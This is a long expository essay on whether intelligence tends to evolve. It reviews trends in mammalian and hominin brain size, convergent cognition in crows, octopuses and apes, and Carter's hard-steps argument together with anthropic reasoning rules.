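The encephalization quotient (EQ), the standard measure of relative brain size, may have distorted earlier results. It assumes that one exponent, such as Jerison's two-thirds, describes how brain size increases with body size in all animals, large or small. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, tested this on 1,504 mammal species and found that the exponent gets smaller as animals get larger. They estimate that brain size responds about 44 per cent less to a given change in body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. A formula that ignores this overestimates how large an elephant's or a whale's brain should be, so their actual brains look small by comparison.

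Venditti and colleagues included the curve when they looked for long-term trends. They estimated how much relative brain size had changed along each species' ancestry, and checked whether species with more change had larger relative brains. If increases and decreases had been equally common, there would be no such link. They found a link across mammals as a whole, but it came entirely from three orders: primates, carnivores and rodents.

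| Group | Shultz and Dunbar | Venditti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | Rise, steepest in monkeys and apes | Rise, the strongest of all |
| Carnivores | Rise, but not in the cat branch | Rise |
| Rodents | Not included | Rise |
| Whales and dolphins | Rise | No trend |
| Horses, rhinoceroses and tapirs | Rise, clear only in horses | Too few species to test separately |
| Even-toed hoofed mammals | No trend overall, but a rise in camels and their relatives | No trend |
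| Bats | Not included | No trend |

The studies agree on primates and, broadly, on carnivores. They disagree on whales and dolphins, perhaps because using a curve changes the results most for these animals.

Brains grew in only three orders, but those orders contain just over half the species in the sample. Growing brains are therefore unusual among mammals when counted by order but fairly common when counted by species, so Lineweaver's complaint about unequal groups applies in both directions.

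The results for primates look like a driven trend. Venditti and colleagues estimate that brain mass increased along more than 80 per cent of the branches of the primate family tree, while body mass increased along fewer than 65 per cent. They also estimate that relative brain size has been rising for more than 55 million years. Their method resembles McShea's comparison of ancestors with descendants, but they calculated the ancestors' brain sizes instead of measuring them. The calculation also used the trend they had already found, so the 80 per cent figure illustrates that trend more than it confirms it.

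On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed at about 23 times the typical rate for mammals. Other branches also had extreme rates, such as about 21 times the typical rate on the branch to a small African mouse and 16 times on the branch to living elephants. These rates measure how fast relative brain size changed in either direction, so a high rate does not necessarily mean that relative brain size increased.

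*Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, a newer study, describes the rise in primate brain size as a ratchet. Species first grew larger bodies, which protected them from predators, and developed larger brains later, as living in large groups became their main defence. The switch took 2 million years in one case and 8 million in another. Venditti and colleagues doubt that brains lag behind bodies at all, because they think the curve explains the apparent lag.

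By McShea's test of the minimum, the trend in mammals as a whole still looks passive. Shrews and other insect-eaters show no rise in relative brain size in either of the large comparisons, and bats show none in the one that included them. Bats are one of the largest orders of mammals, so the lack of a rise is not confined to a few rare species. Within this wider passive trend, primates appear to have had their own drive towards larger brains. Sagan was therefore right that the largest brains have become larger, but this did not require a general drive towards intelligence. Drake's claim that the increase happened in all varieties of animals is wrong.

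### The human lineage

Fossils are better at showing when human brains grew than why. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies into a single series of 233 skulls from the past 3.2 million years. He found four phases:

| Years ago | Brain size |
|---|---|
| 3.2 to 2.0 million | Little change |
| 2.0 to 1.5 million | Growth |
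| 1.5 to 0.7 million | Little change |
| 700,000 to 10,000 | Growth |

For about 2 million of the 3.2 million years, then, brains hardly grew, though they could have changed faster. Gingerich estimates that average brain size typically shifted by 0.15 standard deviations, or about 1.5 per cent, from one generation to the next, which is similar to what biologists measure for various traits in living animals. If every shift had been upwards, brains would have doubled in under 1,200 years, so nearly all the shifts must have cancelled out.

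The phases depend to some extent on how Gingerich handled the data. Skull by skull, the series drifts less than a random walk would. The two periods of growth stand out only after he groups the skulls into blocks of 100,000 years and smooths the result, but the growth in both periods is then more consistent than chance would produce. Each boundary between phases could be off by several hundred thousand years. Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, used a different method on 193 skulls and also found that rapid growth began about 2.1 million years ago.

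Something therefore probably pushed brain size up in this lineage, even if large brains were a by-product of selection on other traits. Neither side in the dispute denies that. Lineweaver warned against treating the ancestry of the biggest-brained primate as typical, and other human relatives are a fairer test.

Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, list average brain volumes for many of them:

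| Species | Average volume | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 1,415 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene (before about 11,700 years ago) | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | 1,330 ml | over 500 |
| *Homo naledi* | 512 ml | 2 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 426 ml | 1 |

Tattersall and colleagues argue that brains grew separately in at least three lineages of *Homo* at about the same time. They infer that the cause must have affected all of them, across very different climates and continents. Three parallel increases in brain size would be good evidence of a driven trend within the genus if there were no exceptions.

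*Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* are exceptions. *Homo naledi* lived about 300,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* was appearing, and its brain was not much larger than that of *Australopithecus afarensis* 3 million years earlier. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago and stood about a metre tall. Mahon notes that it made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 ml, roughly the size of a chimpanzee's.

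Either species is a true reversal only if its ancestors had larger brains, and those ancestors are uncertain. Weber describes *Homo floresiensis* as a case of island dwarfism, which suggests it descended from *Homo erectus*. If so, its brain shrank by more than half. If it came from something like an australopith, its brain may never have grown much. Weber regards *Homo naledi* as a primitive side branch, which would mean its brain stayed small rather than shrank. Either way, the smallest brains among human relatives were about as small 100,000 years ago as they had been 3 million years before. A passive trend would produce this result in McShea's test of the minimum.

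Researchers tend to set these two species aside. Gingerich calls them outliers, Weber left them out of his main analysis, and Tattersall and colleagues do not think they belong in *Homo*. Leaving them out is reasonable when tracing the ancestry of living people, and Weber found that including them barely changed his results. But it would be a mistake in a study of whether human relatives generally evolved larger brains, because it removes the lineages that did not. If each lineage were equally likely to evolve a larger brain or not, three lineages would all do so one time in eight, and at least three out of five would do so half the time. This calculation ignores how large the increases were, but it shows that a handful of lineages cannot prove much.

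### Have human brains shrunk recently?

The figures from Tattersall and colleagues imply that the average human brain has shrunk by 11 per cent since the Pleistocene, a decrease they call dramatic. They think symbolic thought, probably set off by the invention of language, gave people a new way of using their brains, so that modern thinking departed from the trend towards larger brains. Gingerich also finds a decrease since the end of the Pleistocene, but a slight one.

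In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and his colleagues dated the decrease to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge stored in the group, and compared them with ants, whose colonies also divide up decision-making. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no decrease. They objected that few of the skulls came from the period of the supposed decrease, and that those few came from widely separated parts of the world where complex societies arose at different times.

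The disagreement is hard to resolve because there are so few older skulls. Tattersall and colleagues had only 29 from the Pleistocene, with volumes from 1,285 to 1,775 ml, so a few different finds could noticeably change the average. Body size also matters. If people had become about 16 per cent lighter over the same period, Jerison's formula would predict an 11 per cent smaller brain, so a reduction of that size would leave their EQ unchanged.

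Even a real decrease would not show that people had become less intelligent. Mahon points out that healthy human brains today vary from 1,100 to 1,800 g among people with apparently similar abilities, a difference far larger than the 11 per cent in dispute. But a decrease would be another reversal, in the lineage that people most often cite as proof of a steady rise. None of these researchers finds that human brains have grown in the past 10,000 years.

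## What the minds of other species show

Researchers can test the minds of living animals directly, which they cannot do with fossils, and the results help them judge whether human intelligence was a freak event. If complex thinking evolved in several lineages that separated long ago, its evolution probably did not require extraordinary luck.

Clever animals outside the human lineage are better evidence that intelligence evolves easily than humans are, because no observation selection effect guarantees that humans would find them. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, which bats use to navigate by listening for echoes. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on all planets with observers like us or on only 1 per cent of them. Humans could have evolved without bats, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the first possibility 100 times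 as likely as the second.

Repeated cases strengthen the inference quickly. As a toy example, suppose that 1,000 lineages each had a one-in-a-million chance of evolving a crow-like mind. The chance that at least one would evolve it is about one in 1,000, and the chance that at least two would is about one in 2 million. Two clear cases would make such long odds very hard to believe. But the calculation treats the lineages as independent, which some critics dispute.

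### From eyes to minds

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris draws an especially bold conclusion from convergent evolution, that sentience is "an evolutionary inevitability". In *Eyes to See, Brains to Think*, Conway Morris (2024) notes that the camera eye, which octopuses and humans share, has evolved at least seven times, including once in a jellyfish. The compound eye, the main alternative, has evolved at least four times, including once in relatives of the starfish. He finds that other senses, from smell to echolocation, have also evolved repeatedly, and suggests that nervous systems may converge as well, so that all minds are of one kind. He bases his conclusion about sentience on social play, song and tool-making in birds, especially crows.

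The argument is weaker for minds than for eyes. Unrelated animals evolved similar eyes because light behaves the same way everywhere and only a few designs form a sharp image. Nobody has shown that there are equally few ways to think. Sentience, the capacity to have experiences, is also different from intelligence, and an animal could have many experiences without being able to solve hard problems.

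A list of lineages that evolved high intelligence also can't show that it was inevitable without a count of the lineages that had the same opportunity and did not evolve it. Mayr's objection that nearly every lineage has managed without high intelligence still applies. Convergence can show that high intelligence was not a freak event, which is a much weaker claim than inevitability.

### What other animals can do

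*Children of time* (2023), a paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, counts at least eight groups in which social, tool-using animals with complex minds evolved: octopuses and their relatives, parrots, the crow family, elephants and their relatives, whales and dolphins, apes, Old World monkeys, and New World monkeys. The table gives some examples, with approximate dates for the last ancestor each group shared with humans.

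| Group | Last ancestor shared with humans | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses and cuttlefish | at least 560 million years ago | Some octopuses carry shells around as portable shelters; cuttlefish can wait for better food |
| Crows and parrots | 320 million years ago | Some crows make hooked tools; keas, parrots from New Zealand, can disable baited traps with sticks |
| Elephants | 100 million years ago | They break off branches to use as fly swats and have excellent memories |
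| Dolphins | 85 million years ago | Some learn to use tools from one another |
| Chimpanzees | under 10 million years ago | They make tools, and groups have their own customs |

The octopus is the most informative of these because it is so distantly related to us. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the ancestor it shares with humans was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. Elephants are much more closely related to us, but they too evolved intelligence separately from apes. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that rates elephants as comparable to the non-human great apes, based on their tool use, sense of number, empathy and ability to recognise themselves in a mirror.

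Most of these examples show what animals do but not how they do it. An octopus that carries a shell might be planning ahead, or it might have inherited a tendency to carry shells. Experiments can sometimes distinguish between such explanations, but even some famous experiments have failed to do so.

### Betty and the bent wire

In 2002 researchers gave captive New Caledonian crows a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube. After her mate flew off with the hook, a crow named Betty bent a straight piece of garden wire into a new one and lifted out the bucket. The result became a textbook example of animal insight, and Shulman and Bostrom cite it as evidence of convergent intelligence.

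At the time, scientists had only briefly glimpsed four cases of hook-making in the wild, none of which involved bending. Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016), in *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, describe later experiments in which 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from the stems of a shrub and used them to get food out of holes in logs. Ten deliberately bent some or all of their tools. Most trapped the stick underfoot and pulled or twisted it with the bill, but one wedged sticks upright in holes and pulled them sideways, as Betty had done. *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows* reports that 16 of the 18 detached stems with a pulling technique that nobody had conclusively documented before.

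Betty had come from the wild as a young bird, so she may have been applying an old routine to a new material. Rutz and colleagues criticise the original experiment for lacking a simple control, a task in which the wire did not need bending. If Betty had bent it anyway, habit would have been the better explanation. They do not claim that she understood nothing. In a later study she learned, over many trials, both to bend straight strips of aluminium and to partly straighten U-shaped ones, which is hard to explain by a fixed habit.

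The correction removes a famous example but not the general finding that some birds can solve this problem. Rutz and colleagues think rooks are now the best case. Captive rooks have also made hooks from wire, and nobody has seen wild rooks use tools to get food, although they might bend materials when building nests. Researchers have since observed hook-bending in cockatoos, and *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* reports it in apes.

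*Can hook-bending be let off the hook* reports that human children failed the task up to the age of five, and that most did not succeed until they were eight. Few people would conclude from this that a crow is more intelligent than a four-year-old. By the same reasoning, an animal that fails a test humans find easy may still be intelligent in other ways.

### Two tests for 36 species

Comparing species is easier if they all take the same test. In 2014 Evan MacLean and his colleagues gave two tests to 567 animals from 36 species, as *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes. Both tests checked whether an animal could stop itself from making an obvious but mistaken move:

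- **A-not-B task.** The animal learned that food was always in one place. It then watched the food move to another place, and failed if it searched the old one.
- **Cylinder task.** The animal learned to take food from the open side of an opaque cylinder. The researchers then replaced it with a transparent one, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall.

Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of how well a species did. Social group size was not a strong predictor, which is evidence against the idea that social life explains differences in intelligence. However, *The comparative science of "self-control"* questions whether the study reveals how self-control evolved. Neither task makes an animal turn down a small reward now for a larger one later, which is what many researchers mean by self-control.

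The link with brain size is also less general than it first seemed. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalysed the A-not-B scores and found that monkeys and apes were the only group to do better than chance. Among mammals, brain size was clearly linked to score only in monkeys and apes. The paper presents this as evidence that only monkeys and apes have self-control, but its test for birds seems to have used just three species, too few to show that birds in general lack it.

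*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these three members of the crow family match great apes on the cylinder task despite having much smaller brains. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that absolute brain size predicted scores among the birds too. Brain size therefore seems to predict performance fairly well within some groups but poorly between distant relatives. This fits the earlier evidence that the number of neurons matters more than brain size.

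Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward, along with great apes and the crow family. Waiting should be harder than holding back a single movement, yet parrots have a reputation for failing the cylinder task, which is meant to test that simpler skill. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* therefore asks whether the task is a poor measure of the skill. An animal might bump into the cylinder's transparent wall because it has little experience of transparent objects, or because it usually explores things by touching them.

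Waiting tests may also be biased. Some researchers suggest that animals whose food takes time to extract or appear will wait better than insect-eaters, whatever their general intelligence. But diet probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots*, African grey parrots, which eat many foods, outperformed macaws, including species with specialised diets.

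Tests that humans design tend to suit animals that resemble humans. Reaching for visible food is a natural task for a monkey, but a dolphin would need a different apparatus to attempt it. More studies that test birds and primates in the same way would help, but *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* finds that such studies are particularly scarce.

### Apes and toddlers

Comparing humans with apes is most useful for explaining how humans became so different. Humans might have stronger mental abilities of every kind, or they might have a few special abilities that led to the rest. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, the special abilities are social, such as learning from other people and working out what they mean.

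In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these explanations on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half (numbers from the notes *Cultural intelligence hypothesis*). The children had not yet learned to read or gone to school. On problems about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees both answered 68 per cent correctly. On social problems, the children did better than either ape species.

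The result suggests that the early human advantage lies mainly in learning from others, since greater general intelligence should have put the children ahead on both kinds of problem. Adults would easily beat chimpanzees at physical problems too, but they have had years to learn from other people. The human brain may also develop a more general advantage after the age of two and a half, which this experiment could not detect.

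The gap between children and apes on social problems may be partly due to the test, since the experimenters were human and only the children were dealing with their own species. This objection is weaker for the physical problems, where the two groups tied, because any such handicap would mean that the apes' real ability was even higher than their scores.

Sutton's remark that language is a thin layer on top of animal intelligence fits the physical results fairly well. Miles, who thinks humans crossed a gap that ordinary primate intelligence could not, can cite the social results. Neither set of results shows how hard it was for human social skills to evolve.

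### Similar circuits built in different ways

Birds lack the six layers of neurons found in the mammalian neocortex, so for the first half of the twentieth century neuroanatomists wrongly assumed that bird behaviour was mostly reflex. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes how researchers overturned that view, then began a long dispute about the origin of bird intelligence.

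In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the connections in a part of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). He found that they resembled the circuits of the mammalian neocortex and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. A few decades later the anatomist Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the neocortex and the DVR grow from different areas, and concluded that they had evolved separately. Karten's supporters kept studying adult circuits while Puelles's kept to embryos, so neither side settled the matter.

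Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined the two approaches. Two of them identified types of brain cell by sequencing the RNA in individual cells, which reveals which genes a cell is using:

- Fernando García-Moreno's team followed neurons in the embryos of chickens, mice and geckos. The mature circuits looked very similar, but they formed at different times, in different orders and in different regions of the brain.
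- Bastienne Zaremba's team made a detailed atlas of cells in the chicken's forebrain and compared it with those of mice and lizards. Birds and mammals had similar circuits made of different kinds of neuron.
- Niklas Kempynck and Nikolai Hecker used machine learning to compare stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop. Mice, chickens and humans shared some of them.

Birds and mammals therefore probably evolved their complex circuits separately, using some of the same genetic tools. They also inherited similar inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells. Experts still disagree about who was right in the older argument. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, says Puelles was right, while the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün thinks the results are closer to Karten's ideas. García-Moreno thinks both men were right. They disagree partly about what counts as the same structure,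 since two circuits can have the same wiring but different cells and origins.

The headline that intelligence evolved at least twice goes a little further than the experiments, which traced how brain regions form, not how animals solve problems. They also studied chickens, mice and geckos, which aren't known for high intelligence. The case for separate origins also depends on when the abilities appeared. *Children of time* notes that the earliest birds had brains no larger relative to their bodies than those of related dinosaurs, and that crows and parrots later evolved relatively larger brains in different ways. Parrots mostly became smaller while keeping large brains, while in the crow family, brains grew faster than bodies.

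### How independent are these cases?

Lineweaver thinks people who cite convergence exaggerate how separate the lineages are. Two groups can converge only as far as they had diverged. The animals that evolved eyes shared ancestors for about 3.5 billion years and have been separate for only about 500 million, or roughly 12 per cent of their history. He compares the genetic machinery they inherited to a set of toggle switches. When thousands of species with the same switches adapt to new conditions, some will flip the same ones, and the results will look like independent inventions.

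Shulman and Bostrom accept that something like this is possible. Eyes of very different designs use the same family of light-sensitive proteins and some of the same controlling genes. The ancestor of humans, crows and octopuses already had neurons, and it may have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. In the toy example at the start, one lucky ancestor could have given all 1,000 lineages much better odds, which would make two clever descendants less surprising.

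But Lineweaver's percentage counts every year equally, though some years matter far more than others. The evidence that complex brains evolved independently is stronger when the shared ancestor had less of a brain. Dolphins and apes inherited a working mammalian brain, so they are weak evidence of independent evolution. Birds and mammals had a lizard-like ancestor and evolved much of their forebrain circuitry separately. The ancestor we share with octopuses probably had no brain, according to *Children of time*, so Lineweaver's objection is much weaker in their case.

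The objection also has more force for conclusions about aliens, Lineweaver's main concern, because aliens would not have inherited our switches. Heads evolved only once on Earth, and he infers that even the beginnings of animal intelligence may have been a fluke. The animals in these experiments cannot rule that out, because they all descend from creatures that already had those beginnings. They can show only that, once simple nervous systems existed, producing an animal about as intelligent as a crow did not require another extremely unlikely event.

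### Whether an animal mind could become a human one

Shulman and Bostrom raise a different objection, that the intelligence of crows or octopuses may be a kind that evolution cannot extend to the human level. Chess programs beat every human, but their methods do not easily transfer to other problems. A crow's brain might likewise be excellent at what crows do and very hard to develop further. Its evolution would then be weak evidence about how hard it was for human intelligence to evolve.

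In slides for a talk, Shulman sets out three ways to interpret the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants:

1. Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once there are nervous systems.
2. Intelligence like that of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus evolves easily, but the step from there to the human level is very hard.
3. The common ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend, and only planets with such luck produce anyone to notice it.

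Clever crows are expected under all three interpretations and so do not help to choose between them. Similar wiring in birds and mammals is a slight reason to think that bird brains could also be extended, but nobody knows whether the differences between their neurons would prevent it. Humans show that one kind of primate brain could be extended to the human level, but there are no other examples. Testing whether other brains, such as those of crows and octopuses, could be extended that far would mean waiting to see how they evolve.

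### Why humans have no rivals

Shulman and Bostrom argue that the first species to reach human-level intelligence may stop others from following, so the absence of other such species on Earth may not show that the step is hard. Humans have caused many extinctions, including, they think, those of all other human species, and now occupy the role of dominant tool-user. If technological species usually prevent others from emerging, most of them will find no equals on their planet even where human-level intelligence evolves easily.

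This explains why no rivals arose after humans appeared, but not why none arose before. Octopuses are often used to show how long an intelligent lineage can go without developing technology. Lineweaver notes that after 600 million years of separate evolution, they do not seem to be close to building radio telescopes. *Children of time* argues that octopuses have been intelligent for far less time than that. The first cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, probably had simple brains like that of the living nautilus. The vampire squid, a deep-sea relative, has a fairly small, smooth brain, whereas several coastal octopuses have folded ones, so the most elaborate octopus brains probably evolved late.

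*Children of time* dates the combination of complex minds, social life and tool use to roughly the past 100 million years in all eight groups it covers. Possible rivals to human intelligence have therefore had less time to evolve than the age of their lineages suggests, though dolphins have had large brains for many millions of years.

The first technological species would probably be alone even if it did nothing to stop others from evolving. If such a species appears every 50 million years on average once animals like crows and apes exist, the chance of another appearing within 300,000 years of the first, about the age of *Homo sapiens*, is only 0.6 per cent. The absence of a rival today is therefore very weak evidence that the step from such animals to a technological species is hard. It isn't evidence that the step is easy either, because humans would also be alone if it had been a one-in-a-billion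 accident.

### Culture that keeps building

The clearest difference between humans and other animals is that human culture is cumulative and has no obvious limit. *Children of time* treats such culture as the minimum requirement for a technological civilisation and lists its preconditions, including general intelligence, social life, tool use and group traditions. Several lineages have evolved these preconditions, often together.

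New Caledonian crows may have gone a little further. In some regions they cut tools with one to four steps from the barbed leaves of pandanus trees. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* reports that captive adults with no experience of these tools do not make them when given the leaves, even if they are skilled with sticks. Young crows watch their parents closely and take a year or more to reach adult skill. Designs differ between regions, perhaps because crows have improved on an older design and passed on the changes. But *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* points to other possible explanations, and even *Children of time*, which favours the cultural explanation, finds no sign that the improvements are open-ended.

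Some monkeys break stones by pounding, and *Children of time* cites a 2023 finding that the resulting flakes are almost indistinguishable from some supposed early cutting tools. Human ancestors may therefore have begun stone technology by using flakes they had made by accident, which would narrow the gap between humans and other species. Neanderthals made multi-part tools and ornaments, and there is some evidence that they had cumulative culture. But they are poor evidence of convergence, because they were so closely related to *Homo sapiens* that the two probably inherited most of the necessary abilities from the same ancestors.

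*Children of time* concludes that the last step was probably not a bottleneck. Complex, social, tool-using animals took more than 500 million years to appear, whereas the human lineage went from an ape-like ancestor to civilisation in less than 10 million. The paper suggests that dolphins, crows, parrots, monkeys or other apes could in principle do the same in the next 10 million years or so. But only one of the eight groups has taken this step, and it is the one that contains the observers. The step may therefore be very rare, even though the only lineage known to have taken it did so quickly.

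Other animals therefore only partly support the tendency claim. Evolution reached minds like those of crows or apes by several routes, at least one of which began without a brain, so it probably faced no extraordinary obstacle between simple nervous systems and such minds. Other animals provide little evidence about how likely such minds are to develop technology. No known animal has exceeded the human level of intelligence, so comparing species cannot show whether intelligence must keep rising or whether superintelligence will follow.

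## What the timing of human origins on Earth shows

The timing of humans' appearance on Earth may be better evidence of how often technological species evolve than the minds of other animals are. The planet is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably become uninhabitable in another 1.1 billion, so humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the time available. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this late arrival suggests intelligent life is very rare. A group of Earth scientists and astronomers has since replied that humans arrived late because the atmosphere would not have supported them earlier.

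### Why human existence is weak evidence

The fact that humans evolved does not show how likely intelligence is to evolve, because only intelligent species can ask how they evolved. This is an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, only one in 10^1000 does. In either case, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis, so this finding favours neither.

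Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, rejects this reasoning as Carter applied it to the origin of life. A run of three heads is evidence that a coin is biased, even for someone who already knows about the run. Whitmire thinks people should likewise consider how probable life on Earth was before it began, and that its existence then favours the view that life starts easily. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) accepts his objection. But a person watching a coin could have seen tails, whereas nobody could have found their own planet lifeless. Nobody picked out Earth in advance either. With enough planets, life will start on a few of them even if it is extremely rare, and anyone who evolves will be on one of those few.

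### Carter's argument from a late arrival

Carter compared two lengths of time. One is how long evolution would typically need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like Earth if the planet lasted for ever. Nobody knows this figure, and it could be anything from millions of years to trillions or far more. The other is how long the planet stays habitable, which depends mainly on its star. He considered three possibilities:

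1. Evolution typically needs much less time than the planet has. Humans should then have appeared early in Earth's history, and they did not.
2. Evolution typically needs about as much time as the planet has. This would be a coincidence, because Carter saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the life of a star.
3. Evolution typically needs much more time than the planet has. Most planets then never produce observers, but the few that do must produce them before time runs out, and often quite late.

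Carter chose the last possibility because it makes a late arrival unsurprising without requiring a coincidence, and he concluded that human-like observers are rare. He rejected the first possibility because he could not think of anything that would have greatly delayed humans, and his argument depends on that reason.

To explain why evolution would take so long, he proposed that it had to pass through one or more hard steps, which are changes whose expected waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

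### Picking locks within an hour

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, worked out what we can learn from the dates of hard steps. In an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote, someone must open five locks in sequence by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. With unlimited time, the hardest locks would usually take the longest, so the times would show roughly how hard each lock was.

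Now suppose that each person has only an hour and that we hear only about those who succeed. The times for one success might be about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks still take noticeably less time, but the other three take similar times. We don't hear about people who would have needed ten hours for the hardest lock, because they ran out of time. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

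The same reasoning gives a formula for planets. Within the habitable period, which lasts for a time T, a very hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment. If we consider only planets that complete all n hard steps, the dates of those steps therefore behave like n points dropped at random on a line of length T. The last point falls before time t only if all n points do, and each has a chance of t/T of doing so. This gives:

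chance that a successful planet finishes by time t = (t/T)^n

The n points also divide the line into n + 1 pieces with the same average length. The last piece is the time left over once observers exist:

expected time left over = T/(n + 1)

For Earth, t is 4.5 billion years and T is about 5.6 billion. With seven hard steps, the chance of completing them all this early is (4.5/5.6)^7, or about 22 per cent, close to the 21 per cent that Hanson calculated.

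| Hard steps | Chance of finishing within 4.5 billion years | Expected time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 billion years |
| 2 | 65% | 1.9 billion years |
| 4 | 42% | 1.1 billion years |
| 7 | 22% | 0.7 billion years |
| 20 | 1% | 0.3 billion years |

Four hard steps fit the remaining 1.1 billion years of habitability best, although one or seven would not be surprising. If there were dozens, humans should have appeared much closer to the end of Earth's habitable period. Carter allowed for only one or two because he expected that period to last about 10 billion years in total, which would put humans near the middle.

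In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate the number of hard steps in two ways. The time remaining suggests about 4, and the roughly 400 million years that life took to appear suggests about 12. They point out that cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since the 1950s. A cell usually needs several rare mutations to become cancerous, and the ages at which people get cancer help show how many.

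The formulas don't show how hard the steps were, because the difficulty cancels out. If four steps each had an expected wait of ten times the habitable period, about one planet in 260,000 would complete them all in time. If each expected wait were 100 times that period, about one in 2.4 billion would. The successful planets would have much the same history in both cases, so we can't use Earth's dates to determine whether the galaxy has many civilisations or one.

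Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one hard step has occurred since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago. If the evolution of humans was the last of seven hard steps, the chance that another fell within those 6 million years would be less than 1 per cent. The change from ape to human could therefore have been one very unlikely event, but probably not a series of them.

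### Did life start early because it starts easily?

Life appeared fairly soon after Earth became habitable, which looks like evidence that it starts easily. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* describes an argument from 2002 that the faster life began here, the more probable it is elsewhere. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) replies that the early date may be another selection effect. If later steps take a long time, intelligent observers seldom evolve on planets where life starts late.

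If five hard steps fall at random points in 5.6 billion years, the earliest would come within the first 400 million years on 31 per cent of successful planets. So an early start is unsurprising even if the origin of life was a hard step. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* also cites an analysis by Spiegel and Turner, who found that conclusions about how easily life begins depend mostly on what people assume beforehand. A later analysis by Kipping narrowed the uncertainty but did not remove it.

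### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Carter's argument assumes that existence alone does not favour easy intelligence, and philosophers disagree about whether that is right. Shulman and Bostrom set out two competing rules:

- **Self-Sampling Assumption.** People should reason as if someone had picked them at random from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings.
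- **Self-Indication Assumption.** People should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

They illustrate the difference with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows all this wakes in a room and later learns that it is one of the first ten.

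| | Before learning the room number | After learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling Assumption alone | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
| With the Self-Indication Assumption | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

Under self-sampling, the room number is strong evidence for heads. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, compared with only one person in 100 after tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. Under self-indication, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number then cancels that advantage, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

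If the group is all intelligent beings that evolved, self-sampling supports Carter's starting point. All of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, so finding oneself on such a planet is no evidence of how common such planets are. But the answer depends on the choice of group. In the rooms example, if the group contained only people who already knew they were in the first ten rooms, their room number would not favour heads.

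Self-indication strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. If most planets with life produce intelligence, there are 10^1000 times as many civilisations as under Hard Intelligence, so the rule multiplies the odds in its favour by about the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if biologists found evidence making Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as the alternative, someone using this rule should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

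It is odd that a rule of reasoning could settle a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. The same rule implies that anyone who thinks there is even a tiny chance that the universe contains infinitely many people like us should become certain that it does. Some philosophers accept this, but others see it as a reason to reject the rule.

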